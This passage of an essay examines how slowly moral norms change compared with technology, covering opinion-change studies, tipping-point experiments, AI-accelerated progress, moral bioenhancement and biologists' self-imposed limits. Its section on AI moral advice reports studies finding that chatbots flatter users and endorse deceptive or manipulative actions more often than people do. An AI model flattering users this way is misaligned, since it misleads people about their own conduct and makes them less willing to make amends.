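Binding rules on nuclear weapons have weakened recently. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 2023, and in October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing. New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. A United Nations treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. The norm against using nuclear weapons has survived, although it is impossible to tell from eighty years without nuclear war how much of that record is due to the norm, to fear or to luck.

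### Changing minds and changing generations

A society's opinions can change because individuals change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. The second process is bound to be slow, so it matters a good deal which one usually accounts for most of the change.

People often answer a survey question differently the second time, but the difference may reflect a passing mood or a slip rather than a change of mind. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested which explanation fits better, using General Social Survey panels that interviewed the same Americans three times, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014. If people had changed their minds, their second answer should predict the third better than their first does. If they had only wavered around a settled view, the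 first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

For example, interviewers asked 2,259 people three times whether the law should allow abortion after rape. Between the first and second interviews, 257 people changed their answer. If all these changes were temporary, about half of them, or 129 people, would be expected to give their new answer again at the third interview. The actual number was 147. The 18 additional people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change.

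Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions and scales. About 40% showed no sign of lasting change, and on most of the others less than 1% of the population seemed to have changed their minds for good. The main exception was gay rights, where all six questions showed lasting changes of mind. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted a lot in those years, but that change came mainly from younger generations. They suggest that gay rights differed because they were constantly in the news and had an active movement behind them. Only a few issues can get that much public attention at once.

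They acknowledge that if everyone moved in the same direction by the same amount, their model would treat the shift as a change in the average and not as people changing their minds. Three interviews over four years may also miss slower changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six longer-running panels, points to growing evidence that people's attitudes change after major life transitions. The later *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* nevertheless reports that researchers generally agree that lasting change in adulthood is uncommon.

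Norms change slowly when change depends on one generation replacing another. If people spend about 60 years as adults, roughly 1.7% of adults are replaced each year. Even if every new adult supported a norm and every person who died had opposed it, support would rise by only 1.7 percentage points a year. American support for same-sex marriage rose that fast for a quarter of a century, although plenty of young people opposed it and some older people did not, so many Americans must have changed their minds. On issues that get less attention, a society that relies on generational replacement will probably move at well under one point a year.

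### Committed minorities

Averages can hide sudden shifts. Some theorists think a new norm makes little progress until its committed supporters reach a critical share of the population, after which most other people follow quickly. Estimates of that share range from 10% to 40%.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the idea in an online game. They recruited 194 people and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added players with instructions to use the same alternative name in every round.

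The five groups where these committed players made up less than 25% kept the old name, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of each group adopted the new name. The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one case, a single extra person changed the outcome.

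The contrast between the groups is impressive, but the 25% figure is less solid than its fame suggests. In a group of 24, one person is about four percentage points, so the experiment could not have located the threshold much more precisely than that. Centola and colleagues say the threshold would differ in other settings.

A naming game can show that a minority without money or authority is able to overturn a convention, and that it may seem to be failing until shortly before it succeeds. It can't show that moral norms change the same way. The players had no reason to prefer one name, didn't think the other was wicked, and lost money whenever they disagreed, whereas a slave owner had strong reasons to resist change and many neighbours who agreed with him. Centola and colleagues also simulated players who were biased towards the old convention and found that the minority needed to be only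 slightly larger, but a simulated bias is not the same as a moral conviction or a financial interest in keeping the old norm.

The game also left out institutions. Each player was free to choose which name to use, but the petitioners of 1792 needed the consent of the House of Lords. A committed minority can also be wrong. Centola and colleagues mention the Chinese government's practice of paying people to steer online discussions, which works on a similar principle.

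### Nazaretyan's balance between power and restraint

Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian scholar of long-term history, offered a more hopeful theory on a much larger scale. In *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes* (Nazaretyan, 2009) he argued that societies survive only if their moral and cultural restraint grows along with their power to destroy. He called this the law of techno-humanitarian balance and wrote it roughly as:

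S = f₁(R) / f₂(T)

A society's stability against dangers of its own making depends on its technological power and the quality of its restraint. When its technological power grows and its restraint does not improve, the society becomes more likely to ruin itself. The same technology makes it safer from droughts, invaders and other outside dangers, so a larger share of its crises will be its own fault.

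His main evidence is a comparison of killing rates over time. He estimated that 20th-century wars killed between 100 and 120 million people, about 1% of the 10.1 billion who lived in that century. He put the 19th-century figure at 35 million out of 3 billion, about the same share. He believed the rate had been higher from the 14th to the 17th century, and that murder was much more common in small early societies. Weapons had become vastly more powerful, so he inferred that something had made people more restrained.

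Nazaretyan supported this with a series of crises. Late Stone Age hunters with bows and spear-throwers wiped out most large animals, and their own numbers collapsed until some tribes took up farming. Cheap iron weapons later allowed rulers to arm all their men, and wars became bloody enough to endanger whole states. Over the following centuries, prophets and philosophers from Greece to China taught people to think in terms of conscience and universal good. He credited the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War, with sparing Europe most religious wars for two and a half centuries. His example of failure is a mountain tribe that acquired American carbines during the Vietnam War. Its members killed off the game, then shot one another, and the survivors scattered.

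Nazaretyan's numbers are shaky. He calculated a century's population by adding the totals for its beginning, middle and end, so he counted many people twice, especially in the 20th century, when people lived longer. He wrote that the Thirty Years' War killed 80% to 90% of adult men in Central Europe, but historians usually estimate that the German lands lost between a fifth and a third of their people. Anthropologists still disagree about how violent early foragers were. But even if the killing rate has only stayed level since the 18th century, that needs explaining, given how far weapons have advanced.

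A more serious problem is that the theory can explain any outcome after the fact, by attributing survival to sufficient restraint and collapse to too little. Testing it would require measuring restraint before the outcome was known. Nazaretyan had no agreed way to do this, and he admitted that the law's universal validity was still hypothetical. People alive today descend from the survivors, so their history will seem to show that societies develop restraint in time.

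His examples are also less comforting than the theory. In most of them restraint came after a disaster, often centuries after the new weapon or tool, and only because other societies survived to learn from it. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to restore the balance. He also thought that societies often overcame crises by adopting ideas from marginal groups they had previously despised. The Quakers of 1688 fit that description, and their example suggests that unpopular moral ideas are worth keeping alive before anyone needs them.

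### A century of progress in a decade

The rates of moral change described so far all come from a world in which technology advanced at roughly its present pace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably make technology advance much faster. This is the strongest argument that ethics changes too slowly. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total intellectual work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI contributes about as much to research as people do, overall research should speed up enormously, and the world could see a century's worth of new technology in less than ten years.

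They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into the decade after 1925. In that compressed decade, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after it starts the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

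A tenfold speedup in technological change would matter because people can't think and argue ten times as fast to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required them to announce such meetings 15 days ahead.

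If technology advances ten times as fast but moral campaigns don't speed up, a 20-year campaign spans as much technological change as 200 years did before.

| Change | Period | Years taken | Equivalent in technological change at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear precedents | 1945 to about 1960 | 15 | 150 years |
| Ban on the British slave trade | 1787 to 1807 | 20 | 200 years |
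| US support for same-sex marriage, 11% to 56% | 1988 to 2014 | 26 | 260 years |
| British emancipation law | 1787 to 1833 | 46 | 460 years |

To keep pace with technology as well as it once did, the campaign of 1787 would have had to win in two years. Generational change would barely help, because only about a sixth of adults are replaced in a decade. People would have to change their minds, and Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that large numbers do so only on the few issues that dominate public debate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many issues to arise at once, including new weapons, the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space, and these would compete for public attention.

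The argument depends on a forecast, and the speed-up would be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to be greatest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning and simulation, and smaller in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Someone who designed a new weapon in a week might still need years to build it, which would leave some time for a norm to form. The table also leaves out the ways the new technology might help campaigners organise faster and AI might help people reason about moral questions. But even a campaign that ran three times as fast as before could still fall far behind the technology.

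### Must ethics keep up?

One reply is that people can settle some norms in advance. The Outer Space Treaty came into force in October 1967, almost two years before anyone walked on the Moon. It barred countries from claiming the Moon as territory and from placing nuclear weapons in orbit, at a time when neither superpower had much to lose by agreeing. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend the same approach for AI. They want governments to start designing institutions now for areas such as the rights of digital beings, and they think rivals may be more willing to agree to share power before they know which of them will be ahead.

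Adopting a norm early works best when people can already describe what they want to forbid. Otherwise the norm can turn out to be too vague, even if it arrives in time. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is clear enough, but its ban on claiming territory left open whether a company could mine the Moon and keep the minerals. In 2015 the United States passed a law saying that its citizens could own what they extracted, and other countries have disputed whether that law fits the treaty.

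Another reply is that a few people may be enough, and persuading a few dozen people is much quicker than persuading a nation. Most Americans don't need to hold the right view of nuclear weapons if the handful of people who could launch them do. In 1962 the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov helped dissuade his submarine's captain from firing a nuclear torpedo, which required no change in public opinion. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want to make it more likely that the politicians and company heads who control the most advanced AI are responsible, competent and accountable.

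A change in norms among a few dozen people is also much easier to undo, since they can be replaced at an election or a board meeting. Unlike Centola's players, each rival company may profit by breaking a norm that the others keep. The fewer people in control, the more harm they can do if they are badly chosen. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves count a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, among the main dangers. Relying on so few people is reasonable as an emergency measure, but it needs laws that let others remove them.

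The third reply is that ethics may not have to keep up with technology. Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there. People could then take as long as they liked to work out what kind of future would be best, a period he called the long reflection. Meanwhile, they could go on living their lives and inventing things, provided they did nothing that would irrevocably settle humanity's future. The only norm needed quickly would then be one against irreversible steps.

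The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that stopping everyone on Earth from taking such steps would require something like a world government, which might then refuse to give up its power. He also doubted that a long discussion under such a government would produce better values. Ord's defenders can answer that the nuclear taboo has held so far without a world government. But states that observe that taboo are avoiding an act that would probably bring disaster on themselves, while states that followed a norm of waiting would have to give up wealth and military advantage.

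A further difficulty is that the long reflection in Ord's plan begins only after humanity has reached safety, so it can't help humanity get there. If building superintelligence is irreversible, governments would have to agree to wait before anyone built it, and each would need a way to check that the others were waiting too. New START let American and Russian inspectors count each other's warheads, but Russia stopped the inspections three years before the treaty expired.

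## The proposal to improve moral motives by biomedical means

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed that scientists look for drugs or genetic treatments that would make people more moral. They called this moral bioenhancement and defended it at greater length in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They conclude from the slowness of moral change that medicine must supplement ethics, while other writers take it as a reason to doubt that ethics can protect humanity.

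### The argument

Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. It is easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups, so people care mostly about those close to them and about the near future.
3. Technology is giving more and more people the means to do catastrophic harm.
4. Moral education works too slowly to make people fit to hold such means.
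5. Therefore scientists should look for biomedical ways to strengthen moral motives.

The British philosopher John Harris thought the first step was plainly false. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) cited Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up a plane with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that chances to save so many people are rare. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Harris also cited vaccination, which has saved millions of lives. Persson and Savulescu answered that the World Health Organization took ten years to eradicate smallpox, and that someone who spread the virus deliberately could kill as many people much faster.

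Harris is right that prevention can save more lives over time than a killer takes. But the first step holds for extinction, because one successful attempt would be irreversible, so people would have to foil every attempt.

The claim about small groups resembles what Anders said about the limits of imagination. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of their book, Persson and Savulescu (2012) add that people feel little responsibility for harms they merely fail to prevent or play only a small part in. By the middle of the 20th century, a few states had technology that could destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will have such technology in this century, such as biological weapons or AI, but they offer no calculation for that number.

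Persson and Savulescu argue that education is too slow, because morals have improved far less than technology in the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers. They distinguish between the doctrines people profess and the motives they act on. The campaigns against the slave trade and for same-sex marriage changed doctrines and laws within decades, but Persson and Savulescu think motives change more slowly. They cite the massacres in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s to show how quickly people can relapse. Unlike scientific knowledge, which accumulates, a person's moral development largely dies with them, so every generation has to start its training again.

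This comparison leaves out institutions. A constitution or a court can preserve a moral advance even if people are no more moral than their grandparents were. Persson and Savulescu reply that institutions cannot handle the threats unless morally responsible people control them. This is true, but the people who control institutions are far fewer than the hundreds of millions Persson and Savulescu would like to treat.

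Persson and Savulescu would mainly strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which they believe have a biological basis. One piece of evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Identical twins made and accepted strikingly similar offers, but fraternal twins did not. Persson and Savulescu don't expect drugs to replace moral education, which they think may still play the largest part. They compare moral education to practice in learning a language, which takes most people a long way but won't turn them into Shakespeare.

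### Eight thousand dangerous people

Persson and Savulescu worry about both malice and apathy. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* similarly distinguishes deliberately destructive inventions, such as nuclear weapons, from dangers that grow because people won't change their habits, such as antibiotic resistance. Even a weak treatment might help against apathy, since a democracy needs only a majority willing to make sacrifices. Malice is harder to counter because one person may be enough to cause a disaster.

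Suppose that one person in a million would cause a catastrophe if given the means. That is 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. Even a treatment that worked on 99% of them, which would make it more effective than most medicines, would leave 80. If those 80 all had the means, humanity would be hardly any safer. Harris similarly objected that Persson and Savulescu regard even a few malevolent people as an unacceptable risk but propose a treatment that could only reduce malevolence, not eliminate it.

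The treatment looks better if the means to cause a catastrophe are hard to get. Suppose each dangerous person, acting alone, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting them in any year. With 8,000 such people, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is about 55%. If treatment cut their number to 80, the chance would fall to about 0.8%, and the cumulative risk would take a century to reach 55%. But governments could reduce the risk just as much, without treating anyone's brain, by making the means a hundred times harder to get.

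If the means instead became a hundred times easier to get, the 80 untreated people would bring the yearly risk back to 55%. The spread of dangerous technology is therefore a reason both to want moral enhancement and to expect that it won't be enough.

A voluntary scheme would do much worse. If nine-tenths of humanity took the treatment but only a tenth of the 8,000 did, 7,208 of the 8,000 would remain dangerous, and the yearly risk would fall from 55% to 51%. In 2008, Persson and Savulescu argued that safe and effective moral enhancement should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. They have since left the question open. Some people might also evade a compulsory scheme. If 1% of the 8,000 did, about 159 dangerous people would remain instead of 80.

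Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, want moral bioenhancement to be voluntary. They argue that humanity is heading for extinction, for a totalitarian state that prevents extinction by watching everyone, or for a future in which people have chosen to become more moral. They think policing alone would require drastic surveillance, because someone making a virus in a basement laboratory can easily hide or move it. They reject both compulsory treatment and a police state because they regard the loss of freedom as itself an existential harm. The treatments they favour would make people think further ahead and respect one another's liberty.

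Such a scheme could help with apathy, since volunteers who cared about the distant future might vote for costly precautions and tighter controls on dangerous materials. But Rakić and Ćirković do not explain how it would reach the 8,000, most of whom would presumably decline.

Rakić and Ćirković's hopes for the volunteers are also hard to reconcile with humanism. They want enhancement to produce "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than people have now. They think that post-persons would be unlikely to harm ordinary humans, but that if post-persons ever judged it right to wipe humans out, that judgement would be morally superior to the humans' wish to live. This follows only because they define post-persons as better moral judges. The definition gives ordinary people no way to check whether the enhanced volunteers meet it, and a mistake could be fatal.

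### What the drugs have done so far

The best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and bonding. Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, gave male students in Zurich a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo, then had them play a game for real money. An "investor" with 12 units could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them to a stranger. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the stranger could return any amount. Of the 29 investors who took oxytocin, 13 (45%) sent all 12 units, compared with 6 of the 29 (21%) who took the placebo. Average transfers were 17% higher with oxytocin. The hormone made no difference when a random mechanism replaced the stranger, so it did not simply make the men more willing to take risks.

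The evidence was weaker than the paper's title suggests. Kosfeld and colleagues used a statistical test for an increase only. A test that also allowed for a decrease would have put the probability of a difference that large arising by chance at nearly 6%, just over the usual 5% limit.

Trust is also different from good morals. Men in the stranger's role who had taken oxytocin returned no more money than those given the placebo, and Kosfeld and colleagues warned that selfish people could use the hormone to exploit others. Persson and Savulescu suggested that raising everyone's oxytocin would make people more trustworthy as well as more trusting. They relied on a study in which more trustworthy players had higher natural levels of the hormone. The Zurich experiment is a better test because it changed people's oxytocin levels, and it found no increase in trustworthiness.

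A much larger trial did not confirm even the increase in trust. According to the University of Antwerp's *What makes us trust another person?*, the psychologist Carolyn Declerck and her colleagues tested 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp, half of whom took oxytocin. *Oxytocin and Trust* explains that some of the men sat together before the game, as the Zurich students had done, while others stayed in private cubicles and never met. The researchers had registered in advance their prediction that oxytocin would increase trust more among the men who had met, but in 2020 they reported no effect in that group. A later analysis found tentative signs of an effect among distrustful men who had stayed in the cubicles.

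Newer trials provide conflicting evidence on that hint. In August 2026 a team that included Declerck and Ernst Fehr, one of the original Zurich researchers, published a trial of 359 men who had scored as distrustful on a questionnaire. Those who took oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money to an anonymous stranger, according to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*. The increase was almost 17% when the team added 219 distrustful men from earlier research, as the working paper *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust* (Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, 2025) had done.

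But Kroll et al., who repeated the 2005 experiment with 211 people, found no increase in trust. They still found none after adding 321 people from Declerck's trial, and the result did not depend on how trusting people were at the start. The trials may disagree because the 2026 players were strictly anonymous, or one of the results may be due to chance. On the most favourable reading, oxytocin makes distrustful men about a sixth more trusting in a laboratory game, and no one has shown that it makes a malevolent person less dangerous.

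Oxytocin might even make some moral faults worse. In 2011 the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues asked people to consider sacrificing one person to save several others. Those who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own, while race made no significant difference among those who had taken a placebo. The same researchers found that oxytocin made players in a money game more cooperative within their team, but also less cooperative with outsiders when this protected their team. Persson and Savulescu accept these results and reply that oxytocin would have to be combined with reasoning against racism. This concession weakens their proposal, because favouring one's own group is one of the main faults they want to cure.

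They also discuss citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the availability of serotonin in the brain. In a 2002 experiment, people who had taken it divided money more fairly. In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, a different drug and a placebo on separate occasions. After citalopram, the volunteers were less willing to approve of directly killing one person to save several. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, which could mean they had become more forgiving or easier to exploit.

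Large trials of other hormones give little reason for optimism. PsyPost's *Testosterone boost has no effect on men's risk taking or generosity* describes a trial of 1,000 men in which a testosterone gel, given to half of them, did not change how generous they were. The same drug can also affect people differently. Dolan's (2026) *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* reports a trial of 54 men in which oxytocin increased donations by those who had experienced more adversity as children. The trial was small, so its result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, but it suggests that giving hundreds of millions of people the same treatment could make some of them less generous.

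### What counts as moral improvement

Crockett's first result raises the problem that people disagree about what counts as moral improvement, which better drugs would not solve. A follower of Kant could welcome a pill that made people refuse to kill one person to save five, while a utilitarian could think it had made them worse. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and identified six main groups of arguments, one of which was about whether people could ever agree on what moral bioenhancement should involve. The question is still open, and *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, which plans a review of the arguments about a newer class of candidates, mentions the same difficulty.

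Persson and Savulescu answer that their aim is modest. Hardly anyone defends indifference to distant strangers or to large numbers of victims, so biomedical treatment would mostly help people do what they already believe is right. They liken this to treating smokers who know they should stop. The answer works reasonably well for voters who believe they should do more about climate change.

The proposal works badly for fanatics. Harris (2016) notes in *Moral Blindness* that Persson and Savulescu themselves later distinguished a treatment that ensures people become more moral from one that only makes them more motivated to be moral. A terrorist who thinks mass murder is his duty may already be strongly motivated to be moral, and strengthening that motivation could make him more dangerous. Persson and Savulescu could reply that they would increase his altruism, not his devotion to duty. But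 if the extra altruism went mainly to his own people, as De Dreu's experiments suggest it might, he could become more willing to kill for them.

### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection is that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would also abolish virtue, because good conduct has moral worth only if the person could have chosen otherwise. He bases this on his reading of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God describes man as "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

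Persson and Savulescu reply that a strong motive is not a compulsion. They believe that women are on average more altruistic and less physically aggressive than men, and nobody concludes that women are less free. They also borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a device in a man's brain would force him to choose rightly if he were about to choose wrongly. He chooses rightly for his own reasons, so the device never activates. He could not have chosen wrongly, yet he still seems to deserve praise.

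This is a good answer if the treatment only strengthens motives people already have. It is less convincing for the "god machine", an imaginary device that Persson and Savulescu discussed in 2012, which removes an immoral intention as soon as someone forms it. Rakić and Ćirković say "police machine" would be a better name. A person whose intention it removed would deserve no credit for behaving well. Yet the example of the 8,000 suggests that something like it would be needed, because a gentle treatment would leave too many dangerous people.

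Harris wrote that he would not wish to give up freedom for survival, though he admitted he might lack the courage to make that choice. Jonas's ban covered both the existence and the essence of humanity. If protecting humanity's existence required interfering with its freedom, his rule would seem to forbid both using the treatment and refusing it.

### Who would choose it, and when

Unenhanced people would have to decide to enhance themselves. *Moral Enhancement Won't Work* (Andersson, 2014) argues that the moral failings that make enhancement desirable would also prevent people from choosing it. Persson and Savulescu call this a "bootstrapping problem". They doubt that the research would be hard to fund, and worry more that people would use the results unwisely, as they have used other technologies.

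Andersson's objection is too strong if he means that flawed people can never choose to improve. Weak-willed smokers buy nicotine patches, and selfish people vote for taxes that they would never pay voluntarily. But a smoker who quits gets most of the benefit himself, whereas moral enhancement mostly benefits strangers, so a selfish person would prefer to leave the treatment to everyone else. He might still vote for a law that required everyone to take it, which is another reason why the proposal keeps moving towards compulsion.

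Timing is a more serious problem. Persson and Savulescu admit that moral bioenhancement worthy of the name is "practically impossible at present" and may arrive too late. Harris points out that people would have to wait for a treatment to exist, then for everyone to receive it, and then even longer to learn whether it worked. The record since then supports him. It took 21 years to get from the first oxytocin experiment to a disputed effect in one group of men, and no regulator has approved a drug to make healthy people more moral. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up drug development less than it speeds up most other research.

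Persson and Savulescu would also treat some children, because motives are easier to shape while they are developing. If governments treated only children, it would take about 60 years for treated people to make up the whole adult population. Changing the genes that parents pass on would take even longer. Taylor (2023), in *Biotechnology's Potential Impact on the Cycles of Civilization*, considers such genetic changes the only promising way to alter human behaviour enough.

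Critics have also accused Persson and Savulescu of making the delay worse. In their 2008 paper, they warned that drugs that make people cleverer would speed up science and so give malicious people better weapons. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objected that faster science might be what makes moral enhancement possible. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that holding back cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never proposed a halt. They had called faster science worse in one respect, not worse overall, and wanted some of it directed towards moral enhancement.

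That leaves a proposal to fund research, which is easy to accept. But its proponents argued that the danger is urgent because moral education is slow, and their remedy has so far been slower than the campaign that ended the British slave trade. It may be worth pursuing as a long-term project, but governments can't count on it to control weapons that people may be able to build within a decade or two.

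### Moral advice from AI

An AI adviser could reach people much sooner than a drug. In 2018 Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini described an "artificial moral advisor" that would tell people which choice best fits their own moral standards. Harris's objection about freedom has little force here, since a user can ignore the advice. The idea also suits Harris's view that education and better reasoning are the only proven forms of moral enhancement. He argues that racism rests largely on false beliefs, which people can correct with evidence.

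Some experiments are encouraging. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. These ratings show that people are willing to listen to such advice, but not that the advice is good or that anyone would act on it.

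Other results from 2025 are worrying. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that chatbots were more biased than people towards doing nothing in moral dilemmas, and that most leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated these answers as better and were more inclined to use the model again.

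Models released since then may flatter less. But a company that depends on pleasing its users has a commercial reason not to tell them they are in the wrong, and the users in Cheng's experiments preferred not to hear it. People would be reluctant to use an AI adviser that challenged them, just as they would be reluctant to take a pill to improve their moral motives.

Even a very good adviser would mainly help people who want to act well but are unsure how. Persson and Savulescu would object that people often know what is right but aren't motivated to do it, and none of these experiments tested whether AI can motivate them. The 8,000 have no reason to ask for moral advice. They might well ask the same system how to make a weapon, so in their case, whether the system refuses to help matters more than how well it reasons about ethics.

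## Limits biologists set on themselves: gene editing and mirror bacteria

Persson and Savulescu hoped to change the motives of whole populations. Biologists have several times tried the much smaller task of agreeing among themselves that nobody should do certain experiments. Far fewer people have to accept such a limit, and they understand the technology better than any parliament does, so the limit ought to have a good chance of being clear and arriving in time. In 1974 biologists agreed to pause some experiments, and the pause held until they had written safety rules. In 2018 a Chinese scientist ignored a much older principle against editing the genes of future children. Since 2024 biologists have been trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet.

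### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. The American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until someone had assessed the dangers. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would use bacteria to copy DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

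About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded precautions. The riskier the experiment, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some work researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants also ruled out a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his grants in 1981, after he tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without approval.

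The organisers kept the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Sheila Jasanoff and two colleagues argued in 2015 that this had let scientists decide which questions counted as risks. Senator Edward Kennedy had complained much earlier that scientists alone decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. The guidelines also didn't bind private companies such as Genentech, founded two months before. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976, asked a panel of residents to study them, and in 1977 passed an ordinance that applied to everyone in the city.

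The narrow agenda had some advantages. Participants agreed in four days on how to contain bacteria, but they probably could not have settled whether to redesign human beings in that time. The precautions were also easy to loosen, and the NIH began loosening them within three years, as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safe. But postponing the question of whether to alter human genes left it to a later generation with much better tools for altering them.

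### A principle that came early

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting child and the child's descendants carry the change. The worry concerns what Jonas called the essence of humanity. Few people think gene editing of this kind could wipe humanity out.

Two international texts addressed heritable changes to the human genome in 1997, about fifteen years before anyone had a practical way of making them. One was UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights. The Center for Genetics and Society notes that all of UNESCO's member states have adopted it, and that it treats the human genome as part of the heritage of humanity. The declaration forbids the cloning of human beings. It mentions heritable changes only as an example of practices that could be contrary to human dignity, and makes UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee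 responsible for identifying such practices. A government could therefore allow or ban heritable changes and still claim to respect the declaration.

The other text was the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which countries began signing at Oviedo in Spain. Article 13 permits changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. A doctor can tell from this that she may not edit an embryo and implant it. The convention took effect in December 1999, but it binds only the roughly thirty countries that have ratified it. Britain never signed it, partly because it wanted more freedom for embryo research, and Germany stayed out partly because many Germans thought the convention too lax. Heritable changes had already been a crime in Germany since 1991.

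In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to use CRISPR, a defence system found in bacteria, to cut DNA at a chosen place. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported trying it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That October UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a moratorium, or agreed temporary halt, on editing genes that descendants would inherit. UN News (2015) reported the committee's warning that such editing would "jeopardize the inherent and therefore equal dignity of all human beings" and revive eugenics.

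The organisers of an international summit in Washington that December wrote that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. David Baltimore, who chaired the summit, had also helped to organise Asilomar. Unlike Asilomar's statement, the summit's went beyond safety, as Asilomar's critics had wanted.

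### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which helps the virus enter cells. The medical case was weak, because clinics could already wash sperm so that a father didn't pass on the virus. The editing was also poor, because it failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people and left one twin with a working copy of the gene. Another woman in the experiment gave birth to a third edited child in 2019.

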